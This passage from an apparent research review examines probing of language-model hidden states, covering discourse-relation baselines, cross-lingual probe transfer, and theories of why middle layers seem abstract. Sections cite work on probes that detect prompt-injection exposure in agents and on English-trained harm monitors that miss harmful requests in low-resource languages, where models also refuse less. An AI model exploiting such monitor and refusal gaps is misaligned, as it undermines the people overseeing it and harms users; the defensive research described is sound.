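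One difference in noise tolerance remained after the correction for scale. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early version of the model separately on fables and fairy tales, on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on texts by Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three cases. Corrected noise tolerance was 1.37 after the bare statements, 1.75 after the tales and 1.87 after Darwin. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between statements and tales runs from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero. Robustness can probably differ even when accuracy is equal, but the evidence for this is weak.

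The study's check for surface cues is more useful for discourse, where most probes score far below the maximum accuracy. A simple classifier given only the words each sentence contained distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones 86% of the time. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote harder pairs in which the moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother or lying to humiliate him, and the word-based classifier scored 63% on these. In the decisive test, the classifier and the probe were trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of the critical words. The word-based classifier fell to 60% while the probe on the fully trained model still scored 85%, so the probe must have used more than individual words.

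### The baselines missing from the discourse study

Eichin and colleagues report no score for always choosing the most common relation, for using only the connective or only the length of the spans, or for an untrained model. They also ran no control task. They compare their results only with DisCoDisCo, a trained system that can exploit the same shortcuts.

Their published counts do supply the first of these baselines, the roughly 27% that a probe would get by always answering ELABORATION. The all-layer joint probe's 61.6% is far above that, but parts of the single-layer curves lie below it. (If the curves average over datasets, the baseline would be somewhat different.)

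A connective-only baseline would matter most. It would be a classifier that gets the connective, if there is one, and nothing from the language model. Suppose that it got 85% of explicit relations right and 30% of implicit ones. With the shares of explicit relations that Jurafsky and Martin report, 47% in English and 22% in Chinese, it would score

English: 0.47 × 85% + 0.53 × 30% = 56%

Chinese: 0.22 × 85% + 0.78 × 30% = 42%.

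The 85% and 30% are invented, but they show that such a classifier could come close to a real probe's accuracy and produce a 14-point gap between languages without any model of discourse. The joint probe's 60.2% would be weak evidence that Aya-23-35B represents anything beyond connectives if the true baseline for English were around 56%, and much stronger evidence if it were 40%.

An even stricter test would copy Reblitz-Richardson's and hold out some connectives from training. One could train the probe on causes marked by "because" and contrasts marked by "but", then test it on causes marked by "since" and contrasts marked by "whereas". A probe that had only learned to detect "because" and "but" would fail.

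Span length is a less obvious shortcut. The probe uses the highest attention score between two spans, which tends to be higher for longer spans because there are more scores to choose from. Suppose that each score has a 1% chance of exceeding 0.5, independently of the others. Two spans of three tokens have nine scores between them, so the chance that at least one exceeds 0.5 is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 9%. For two spans of 15 tokens, which have 225 scores, the chance is 90%. The probe can therefore estimate span length even from a head that has nothing to do with discourse. Length helps predict the label because short spans like "she said" are usually ATTRIBUTIONs. It can also help identify the corpus, which narrows down the possible labels, since RST annotators mostly link clauses while PDTB annotators often link whole sentences. A classifier given only the two lengths would show how well length alone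 predicts the label.

Running the probe on an untrained model as a baseline would detect several shortcuts at once. With random parameters, a head usually spreads its attention almost evenly, so at the 200th token each score is close to 1/200. These scores contain information about a span's position in the text and its length, but hardly any about its meaning.

Results from other tasks suggest that the baseline could be high. Voita and Titov tested probes on 19 relations between nouns, such as the relation between an instrument and its user in "The shaman cured him with herbs". The probe reached 77.0% accuracy on layer 2 of ELMo, and still reached 68.9% when they replaced everything above the word vectors with random values. Much of that 68.9% must have come from the trained word vectors, which a fully untrained model wouldn't have.

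The untrained baseline would also help explain the shape of the curves. In those experiments, the two random layers gave nearly identical results on every task. If the same held for an untrained Aya-23-35B, its curve would be flat, and the trained model's rise up to layers 10 to 15 of 40 would have to come from training.

A control task could assign each word a random relation, then label each pair of spans with the relation assigned to the first word of the second span. In "He studied hard, so he passed", the label would be the relation assigned to "so", as it would for every other pair whose second span began with "so". The all-layer probe might do well at this because it has 3.9 million weights in its first step alone. A single-layer probe has about 107,000 weights and only 192 inputs, so it has less capacity to memorise the labels. Given what Li and colleagues found, the experimenters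 would also have to run the control task on every layer and on an untrained model.

### Why Thai is an easy case

The Thai corpus shows that accuracy can be misleading without these comparisons. The joint probe scored 44 points higher in Thai than in Basque, although the developers of Aya-23-35B list neither language as supported.

This is probably because the Thai corpus contains only explicit relations, so the probe never has to recognise an unmarked relation. Other models also do unusually well on Thai. The probe for Aya-Expanse-8B, a smaller model from the same developers, got 76.4% on Thai and averaged 53.8% over all the datasets.

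A probe could therefore score high in Thai even if the model recognises only a few dozen frequent Thai connectives and represents nothing more general. It would be fairer to compare Thai with the explicit relations in the English or Turkish PDTB-style corpora, whose annotators recorded which relations have a connective.

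## Does a probe trained in one language work in another?

A probe trained in one language often works in another, although usually not as well as a probe trained on the target language. The joint probe of Eichin and colleagues can't show whether a discourse-relation probe transfers between languages, because a probe trained on several languages together can succeed even if the languages share nothing.

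### Why a joint probe can succeed without sharing

Suppose that hidden states have two components. In English, cause is at (1, 0) and contrast at (−1, 0). In Turkish, cause is at (0, 1) and contrast at (0, −1), so the relation varies along the first component in English and along the second in Turkish. A joint probe with weights (1, 1) adds the two components, which gives 1 for both causes and −1 for both contrasts, so it labels all four examples correctly. A probe trained only on English has weights (1, 0) and outputs 0 for both Turkish examples, so it cannot tell them apart. Real hidden states have more than enough components for 13 separate directions.

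Now suppose the languages share a direction, with Turkish cause at (1, 3) and contrast at (−1, 3). The English probe labels both correctly, but the language is still easy to identify because Turkish has a constant offset of 3 in the second component, which is 0 in English.

An offset does more harm if it lies along the shared direction. If Turkish cause is at (4, 0) and contrast is at (2, 0), the English probe, whose cut-off is at 0, classifies both as "cause", but it still gives the cause a higher score. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cause scores higher than a randomly chosen contrast, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

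| Turkish cause and contrast | Joint linear probe, both languages | English probe in Turkish | AUROC of English probe in Turkish | Best linear probe for the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 75% |
| (1, 3) and (−1, 3) | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| (4, 0) and (2, 0) | 75% | 50% | 1 | 100% |

The joint probe makes no mistakes in the first row, where the languages share no direction, but makes one in the third row, where they share one.

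"Language-independent" can mean that the model encodes the property the same way in every language, or that the language can't be identified from the hidden states. Neither implies the other. In the second row, the encoding is the same but the language is easy to identify. The encoding differs in the first row, but a linear probe can identify the language of at most three of the four points (a probe with a hidden layer could identify all four).

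Joint probes can also be misleading about which layers transfer best between languages. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes linear probes that detect whether an AI agent has encountered a prompt injection, meaning instructions an attacker planted in the material the agent works with. In Qwen3-8B, the joint probe for English and Chinese did best at layer 34 of 36, but probes transferred best in both directions at layers 23 to 26. At layer 25, the English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese.

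### The transfer matrix

To find out which case holds in a real model, researchers train a separate probe on each language and test it on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix M, where M(A, B) is the accuracy in language B of a probe trained on language A. The diagonal cells, where A and B are the same, show whether the property is readable in each language, and the off-diagonal cells show whether it is shared across languages. With 13 languages, each layer's matrix has 13 diagonal and 156 off-diagonal cells.

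The loss in transfer from language A to language B is best measured as M(B, B) − M(A, B), which compares a probe trained on B with one trained on A, both tested on B. Comparing M(A, B) with M(A, A) would leave it unclear whether the probe transfers poorly or B is hard for every probe.

A probe's score in another language also means little if the probe fails in the language it was trained on. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes on the middle layer of the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B to recognise errors in subject-verb agreement. Across 17 languages, transfer fell as the syntactic distance between two languages grew (correlation −0.66), as one would expect if similar languages share more. But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant languages in the sample, did no better than chance even in their own languages. Without these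 four, the correlation was −0.47. Leaving them out also narrows the range of distances, which can itself weaken a correlation, so Rahbar concludes that one can't tell from the data how much of the trend comes from failed probes.

### Transfer peaks earlier than same-language accuracy

In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) computed such matrices for 21 languages at every layer of four models. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict how hard a maths competition problem is for people. They used about 3,000 problems for training and 1,000 others for testing, with the same split in every language, so no probe was tested on a translation of a problem it had trained on. They scored the probes by Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, where 1 means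 the same order and 0 means no relationship. Like AUROC, this score doesn't change if every prediction shifts by the same amount.

| Model (layers) | Same language | Best layer | Other languages | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0.822 | 30.05 | 0.783 | 15.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 0.805 | 22.62 | 0.771 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16) | 0.797 | 12.05 | 0.761 | 6.11 |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 0.849 | 14.29 | 0.783 | 8.59 |

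The best layers are averaged over languages or language pairs. Transfer peaked earlier in all four models, within the middle half of the layers in the Llama models and just before it in Qwen3-8B. Civelli and colleagues conclude that the models first form an estimate of difficulty common to all languages, and that later layers make it language-specific.

The evidence that later layers share less between languages is much stronger than the evidence that they are better within a language. For Llama-3.1-8B, applying the probes to other languages at the layer that was best for the training language lowered the correlation by 0.177. Testing each language on itself at the layer that was best for transfer lowered it by only 0.014. The same-language curve must therefore be almost flat between the middle layers and layer 30, and small fluctuations could decide where it peaks. The correlations are also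 slightly too high, because Civelli and colleagues used the test problems to choose both the best layer for each language pair and the strength of the probes' regularisation. With 1,000 problems, this bias is far too small to explain a loss of 0.177.

### A confidence probe in five unseen languages

Instead of comparing layers one by one, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, built a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer. It predicts whether the model's answer to a question is correct. With *h*ₗ as a token's hidden state at layer *l*, it first computes an average over all layers and then applies a linear probe to it:

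*h̄* = Σ αₗ *h*ₗ, where α = softmax(*w*)

*p* = σ(*v* · *h̄* + *b*).

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is correct, and training adjusts *v*, *b* and the layer weights *w*. Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probe on French and tested it in five other languages. The table shows the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-8B at the last token of the answer, on two sets of questions. The figures in brackets are for probes trained on the test language.

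| Test language | MKQA | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.74 (0.77) |
| Russian | 0.80 (0.79) | 0.72 (0.80) |
| Polish | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.75 (0.79) |
| English | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.76) |
| Japanese | 0.64 (0.87) | 0.72 (0.79) |

Kyriakou and colleagues find that the ranking of answers generally gets worse as languages get more distant from French, though on MKQA the probe did better in Russian than in English. With the same model and the same two languages, the drop in Japanese was 0.23 on MKQA but 0.07 on Global-MMLU, so a single dataset doesn't reliably show how much two languages share.

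The probabilities transferred less predictably than the ranking. On Global-MMLU, the average gap between the predicted confidence and the actual share of correct answers was 42 points in Russian, compared with 16 in French. Kyriakou and colleagues attribute such errors to differences in how often the model is right, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy was only five points lower in Russian (22%) than in French (27%), which is too small a difference to explain so large an error. An offset along the probe's direction, as in the third row of the toy table, seems more likely.

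At the last answer token, training gave the early layers less weight than the middle ones, and the weights were roughly similar across probes trained on different languages. Removing middle layers from the average made the probe worse. Removing late layers sometimes improved it in the unseen languages, perhaps because the probe had learned French-specific features from those layers. A probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well as one with learned weights. Removing the middle layers also hurt this probe most, which is better evidence for their role than the learned weights are.

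### The language stays readable

Almost no layer is language-independent if that means a probe can't identify the language from its hidden states. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes on six models to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese from the hidden state of a sentence's last token. Linear probes were right 18–20% of the time on the token vectors that enter layer 1, which is no better than guessing, and 93–99.8% of the time after layer 1, depending on the model.

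The jump is not very surprising. Before layer 1, the last token's vector depends only on which token it is, and a full stop is the same token in English and Spanish. The first attention heads then add information from the rest of the sentence, which makes the language easy to identify.

Averaged over all layers, the probe's accuracy at identifying the language was between 92.9% and 96.2% in five of the models and 85.5% in the other, GPT-OSS-20B. In that model's last layer, the probe recognised only 59% of the Chinese sentences. A joint probe can therefore nearly always identify the language, and if it has a hidden layer, as the discourse probe does, it can apply a different rule to each language.

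A model's hidden states can reveal which language a text is in and still encode other information along a direction shared across languages. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found something close to the second row of the toy table at layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, where the language of a statement and its truth varied along different directions. The paper also trained probes in eight languages to spot questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" These probes transferred worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19, but even at layer 19 an English-trained probe fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer. Shifting the test language's hidden states so that their average matched the training language's recovered much of the loss across layers, so that part of the loss must have come from offsets between the languages.

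Xiao and colleagues recovered nearly all of the rest with a linear map fitted to translated questions, but this is weaker evidence of a shared direction. In the first row of the toy table, a quarter turn would move the Turkish points exactly onto the English ones, and the English probe would then classify them all correctly. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a fitted rotation can transfer facts, such as the capital of a country, between an English model and separately trained models of other languages. Those models share no parameters, so a fitted map can succeed without a shared direction.

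### What else can carry over

A probe can also transfer by relying on features of the text that survive translation. Maths problems keep their numbers and formulas in all 21 languages, and problems with longer formulas may well be harder. A difficulty probe could therefore use formula length, even without a representation of difficulty shared across languages. A probe on factual questions could use names in the same way, since a model is more likely to be wrong about an obscure person in every language.

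*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a "transfer floor" to check whether wording alone could explain a probe's success on new data. The floor is the score of a classifier that sees only the wording and is trained and tested on the same data as the probe. In one case, the training data were statements about cities and the test data were negated statements about Spanish–English word translations. The floor was 50%, while published probes for truth reached 96% and 99%, so wording can't explain their success. Between languages, the floor would show how well a classifier can score using shared names, numerals and punctuation.

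Related languages have more features in common, including an alphabet and many similar words. Ramos Fernandez suggests this is why inference probes transferred well from Japanese but poorly into it. Probes trained on English, Spanish or Dutch could rely partly on cues missing in Japanese, while a Japanese probe had to rely on something more general. If so, transfer between Spanish and Portuguese is weak evidence of a shared representation, and transfer between Turkish and Portuguese is much stronger evidence.

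### Monitoring other languages with English probes

Developers can use probes to detect harmful requests, but labelled examples are much easier to find in English than in Swahili. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of online text and 43.9% in those with the least. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in ten well-resourced languages still ranked them well in other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But requests in the low-resource languages scored lower overall, so a monitor with the original cut-off would miss harmful ones. One or two labelled examples of each kind were often enough to find a better cut-off.

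Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that such tests are too easy because the harmless requests look nothing like the harmful ones. They trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless instructions and then with harmless requests that sound dangerous (how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example). These are some of the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

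| Test language | Unrelated harmless requests | Similar-sounding harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Changing the cut-off can't improve the Amharic result, because AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. Bad translations don't fully explain the losses. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, yet the probe's performance fell ten times as much in Telugu as in Vietnamese. The model's tokenizer splits Telugu into about eight pieces per English word, which may weaken the signal at the last token, but nine languages are too few to tell whether it does.

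The choice of layer may have made the results worse. Balani and Panda used the layer with the highest AUROC in English (layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one). In the difficulty study, the best layers for a single language were often bad for transfer to other languages. An earlier layer might have worked better in Amharic, although Spanish lost almost nothing at layer 23.

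A developer who wants to rely on an English probe should therefore choose the layer by its accuracy in other languages and test the probe in those languages on harmless requests that sound harmful. Each language also needs its own cut-off. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, rescaled the model's internal values separately for each language, which takes no labels, but their detectors of false answers still performed worse when moved between English and Arabic. Training on more languages doesn't always help. In one test in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), retraining a harm probe on ten languages instead of English alone lowered the mean AUROC by 0.006. Where a probe is poor at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, as in Amharic, any cut-off will miss many harmful requests or block many harmless ones.

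### The missing test for discourse relations

For discourse relations, there is still no test of how well a probe trained in each language works in the others at each of the 40 layers of Aya-23-35B. Limiting the test to English, Portuguese, Chinese, Turkish and Italian, which all have PDTB-style corpora, would keep differences between annotation frameworks from affecting the results. Thai could be added for explicit relations. Five languages and 40 layers require 200 probes, or 1,000 with five random starts each, which is little work once the model's activations are stored.

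Every language should have the same number of training examples and the same mix of labels, so that differences in the amount of data can't affect the curves. The small Italian corpus limits how many examples each language can have. Linear probes on the hidden state of the second span's last token could test for a shared direction, and repeating the experiment with attention scores would allow comparison with the published curves. For each cell, the experimenters would report accuracy, AUROC and accuracy after matching the languages' averages, but not accuracy after a fitted rotation.

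Connectives are less of a problem in this test than in a joint probe. "Because" is "çünkü" in Turkish, so an English probe can't succeed in Turkish by recognising the word's spelling. It could still succeed if the model represents the two words similarly, even if the model doesn't represent the relation itself. Training the probe on explicit relations in English and testing it on implicit relations in Turkish, which have no connective, could check for this. The baseline for transfer should include the lengths of the spans as well as their wording.

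Several outcomes are possible:

| Same-language accuracy | Transfer to other languages | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high after layer 15 of 40 | Peaks near layer 15, then falls | The languages share a representation in the middle and diverge later |
| Falls after layer 15 | Falls by about as much | The relations become harder to read in every language |
| Stays high | Accuracy falls, but AUROC stays high | The direction remains shared, and only the offset grows |
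| High in most layers | Near the floor in every layer | Each language has its own representation |

Only the first outcome would confirm that the languages are best aligned in the middle layers. Five languages would be too few to show that transfer depends on how closely languages are related, even though they form 20 ordered pairs. When Rahbar treated 272 language pairs as independent, one effect of language distance looked highly significant (*p* = 0.0006), but it was no longer significant when the 17 languages were the unit of analysis (*p* = 0.155).

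## Why might intermediate layers be the most abstract?

In most experiments that compared layers, probes transferred between languages best in or near the middle half of the stack. There are three main explanations. According to the division-of-labour account, early layers process word forms and late layers prepare the next word in a particular language, so the layers between them are the least tied to either task. According to the compression account, intermediate layers discard details of wording and keep the meaning. The expansion account is nearly the reverse, in that intermediate layers spread texts over more dimensions, which gives a simple probe more distinctions to work with. In all three accounts, a layer is abstract to the extent that it represents a property in the same way regardless of wording or language.

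### Division of labour

If this account is right, language-specific features should be most common in the first and last layers, and features shared across languages should be most common in the middle layers. A model with too few layers to separate the jobs shouldn't have this pattern.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They broke each model's feed-forward computation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activity across the five languages, scaled to between 0 and 1. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, one active in a single language scores 0, and one split evenly between French and German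 scores 0.43.

The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. A model trained without any English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6 of 12. In a 4-layer model, all layers scored about the same. That fits the prediction, but the 4-layer models were also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, so depth was not the only difference. The score also doesn't measure what a feature represents, so a feature that responds to commas would count as highly multilingual.

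The tokenizer often splits Arabic words into small fragments, and Harrasse and colleagues found that the model's first layers, up to layer 3 of 12, reassembled them. The account therefore yields another testable prediction, that shared features should appear later for languages whose words are split into more pieces.

Other evidence supports the account for late layers but not for early ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 540 language-specific features among two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. One possible reason the early layers seem to share more than predicted is that a feature for a string of letters can be active in every language that uses the same alphabet.

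### Compression

Prompt entropy measures how widely the tokens of one text spread over different directions in a layer. With the tokens' hidden states as the rows of a matrix *Z*, the token similarity matrix is *K* = *ZZ*ᵀ, and its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of tokens *i* and *j*. The eigenvalues of *K* give the amount of variation along each independent direction. Dividing them by their total gives shares *p*ᵢ, and

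prompt entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Here are four imaginary texts of two tokens each:

| Token 1 | Token 2 | Eigenvalues of *K* | Shares | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.72 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.00 |
| (10, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 and 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 |

In the first three rows, entropy falls as the tokens become more alike. In the last row, the tokens are as different in direction as in the first, but one is ten times as long, and that alone brings the entropy close to zero.

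In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 embedding tasks, which use one vector per text to classify, cluster or rank texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The gain was 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway up. In an earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), choosing the best layer instead of the last raised the average score from 49.8% to 53.3% for Pythia 410M and from 64.7% to 66.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model already adapted to embedding tasks. Part of a two-point gain may come from picking the highest of many scores.

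In Pythia, a decoder-only model, prompt entropy dips in the same region, and the dip deepens during training. Skean and colleagues infer that these layers balance keeping information against discarding low-level noise. But two curves that both bend in the middle will correlate whether or not one causes the other, and their comparison of architectures counts against a causal link. Entropy stays high throughout BERT and is fairly flat in Mamba, which processes text without attention. Intermediate layers still beat the last one in both, so a model can have good intermediate layers without a pronounced dip.

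Skean and colleagues also tested five image models. Only AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece as a language model predicts text, had an entropy dip and its best layers in the middle. The other four improved up to the last layer. They conclude that training a model to predict the next item produces the dip. This can't be the only reason for good intermediate layers, because BERT has them too and learns by filling in missing words. But BEiT, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, is best at the last layer, so that kind of training doesn't always produce good intermediate layers.

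The dip is caused by one very large hidden state rather than by the discarding of noise. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that it appears when the hidden state of a text's first token, usually a beginning-of-text marker, becomes enormous (last row of the table). They proved that if *M* is the squared length of that token's hidden state and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest share is at least *M* / (*M* + *R*), which is 0.99 when *M* = 100 and *R* = 1. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to this token in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the huge values to one layer, after which their direction is stable.

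We can therefore infer little from low prompt entropy about the tokens that carry the content. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still believe compression helps. In their experiments, linear probes and embedding tasks did best at 25–75% of the model's depth, while next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. A division of labour between layers would also explain both results. Repeating the probes with the first token's growth suppressed would show whether the compression contributes anything.

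Many attention heads put most of their weight on the same token with the huge hidden state, a pattern Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call an attention sink. This could affect the discourse probes of Eichin and colleagues, because those probes used attention scores. A head that puts 95% of its weight on the first token leaves only 5% for the words of the two spans, so the scores could become less informative in the middle layers even if the hidden states do not.

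### Expansion

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where points lie relative to their neighbours. A crumpled sheet of paper fills part of a three-dimensional room, but two coordinates are enough to locate a point on the sheet. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a distance *r* grows roughly as *r* to the power *d*. If *r*ₖ is the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, then

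*d* ≈ log 2 / log(*r*₂ₖ / *r*ₖ).

The dimension is about 2 if the twentieth neighbour is 1.41 times as far away as the tenth, and about 10 if it is 1.07 times as far.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied an estimator of this kind to five 32-layer models. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three English text collections and recorded the hidden state of each passage's last token. The hidden states have 4,096 components, but the estimated dimension was only in the tens. It rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where the peak lasted from about layer 17 to 23.

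The peak depends on both learning and language. Untrained models don't have one, it grew as Pythia was trained, and the dimension stayed low when the researchers shuffled the words. Probes for superficial properties, such as a sentence's length and the words in it, lost accuracy as the dimension rose. Probes for syntax and meaning reached or came close to their best accuracy within the peak. One of these tasks, detecting whether two joined clauses are in a plausible order, is close to discourse. OPT's peak comes late, and its probes also reached their best accuracy late.

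After the peak, accuracy on these tasks stayed roughly constant. Expansion may explain when a property becomes readable, but it doesn't explain why transfer between languages would decline in later layers. Cheng and colleagues also report that models with an earlier peak predict text better (rank correlation 0.65 between the peak's onset and prediction error, *p* = 0.01). The 15 data points come from only five models, so they are not independent and the *p*-value is too low.

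*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) also found the peak in the intermediate layers of every model tested, along with a second peak near the final layer in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

### Can entropy be low where dimension is high?

Prompt entropy and intrinsic dimension are compatible because they describe different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy is calculated from the tokens within one text, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the last tokens of thousands of texts. If every text begins with the same huge vector and ends with a different small one, entropy within each text is close to zero, but the last tokens can still vary in many directions.

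In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured both entropy and intrinsic dimension across texts, using the last tokens of 10,000 texts in three language models. Entropy rose in the early layers and fell in later ones, much as the estimated dimension did. The two measures had appeared to conflict because entropy had been measured within texts and dimension across them.

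They also prove that the rise can't be in the true dimension. A layer that stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor can bend or flatten a sheet but can't turn it into a solid block. Instead, texts move farther apart in the early layers. Near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts, so the ratio *r*₂ₖ / *r*ₖ shrinks towards 1 and the formula returns a larger *d*. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates measure how evenly the variation is spread over directions. On that interpretation, the peak still marks a real change in the model, and "expansion" remains a fair name for it.

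The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of texts. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that texts ending in a noun had a higher dimension than texts ending in a preposition in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. The order reversed when both samples contained 25 different final words, with 400 texts for each word. If a sample has more texts per final word than the number of neighbours the estimator considers, the estimator mostly measures how one word varies with context. Otherwise it measures the variety of final words. With 10,000 texts and 128 neighbours, the switch comes at about 78 different final words. Anyone comparing the dimension of Turkish and Chinese texts would first have to match this variety, since Turkish words take many more forms.

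*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the dimension even fell in the middle layers, while probes for abstract rules improved and the same rule expressed in different vocabularies produced more similar hidden states. Those hidden states came from models while they reasoned, not from ordinary passages. Evidently, abstraction does not always require a rise in dimension.

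### Similar words with different meanings

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that intermediate layers are abstract. It tests whether a layer groups sentences by meaning or by shared words. Each test item has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that reuses most of the anchor's words but means something different. A discourse version might use "He passed because he studied hard" as the anchor, "Diligent work got him through the exam" as the paraphrase and "He passed although he studied hard" as the distractor. A layer succeeds if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

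In versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors fairly reliably. When Rizwan and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens, success often dipped in the middle layers before it recovered. When they used only the last token's hidden state, success stagnated or rose slowly over the same layers. Even models trained specifically to place paraphrases together had trouble when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

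They also trained linear probes to identify each token from its own hidden state. The probes did worst in roughly the middle half of the layers, as the division-of-labour account predicts. But the layers that lost word identity didn't capture meaning any better. Performance on embedding tasks such as classification and retrieval dipped at 40–60% of the depth, where prompt entropy was low or had just begun to rise, and the best scores usually came in the last few layers. A similar dip occurred in a bidirectional-attention model whose entropy hardly changes with depth, so low entropy can't be the general cause of the dip.

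This contradicts Skean and colleagues on which layers are best, though both groups find that the last layer is often not the best. The two studies used different models and a different mix of tasks, and in the newer study the dip is absent for clustering and reranking. The huge first-token vector may partly explain the dip where the researchers averaged over tokens, since it could dominate the average, but it can't explain the poor results for the last token.

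The challenge is weaker for multilingual models because shared words mislead a comparison of two English sentences, but an English sentence and its Turkish translation share almost no words. A probe can also ignore the directions that carry word identity, whereas a plain distance between sentences counts every direction. A layer could therefore do badly on these tests and still have a clean shared direction for cause and contrast. The study does rule out the claim that intermediate layers represent only meaning.

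### A theory of shared directions

These measurements don't explain why a network would learn a shared direction. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive an answer for simplified networks. Their abstraction score α can be applied to discourse relations. For example, subtracting the average hidden state for contrast from the average for cause gives one difference vector in English and another in Turkish. The score is the cosine of the angle between these vectors, so α = 1 means they point in the same direction and α = 0 means they are orthogonal.

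The score predicts transfer. If the Turkish hidden states are centred and roughly normally distributed along the English probe's direction, then

error in Turkish ≈ Φ(−α · *s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *s* is half the distance between the Turkish averages, divided by the standard deviation along the probe. With *s* = 2, the error is 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 0.

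The exact solutions hold for a linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The data have two binary properties, here the relation and the language, with equally many examples of each combination and a strict symmetry between them. The network minimises squared error, and its final readout is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Let ν be the strength of the part of the relation's signal that flips with the language, divided by the strength of the part that stays the same. For a single hidden layer, training ends at

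α = (1 − √(ν_input · ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input · ν_target)).

The direction becomes perfectly shared if either the inputs or the targets have no language-dependent part. With ν_input = 0.5 and ν_target = 0.08, α ends at 0.67. During training, α can rise above its final value, and it can stay near 1 for a long time if the initial weights are very small.

For a network with *L* hidden layers that all amplify the signal equally, the score at layer ℓ satisfies

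arctanh α(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/*L*) · arctanh α(input) + (ℓ/*L*) · arctanh α(*L*).

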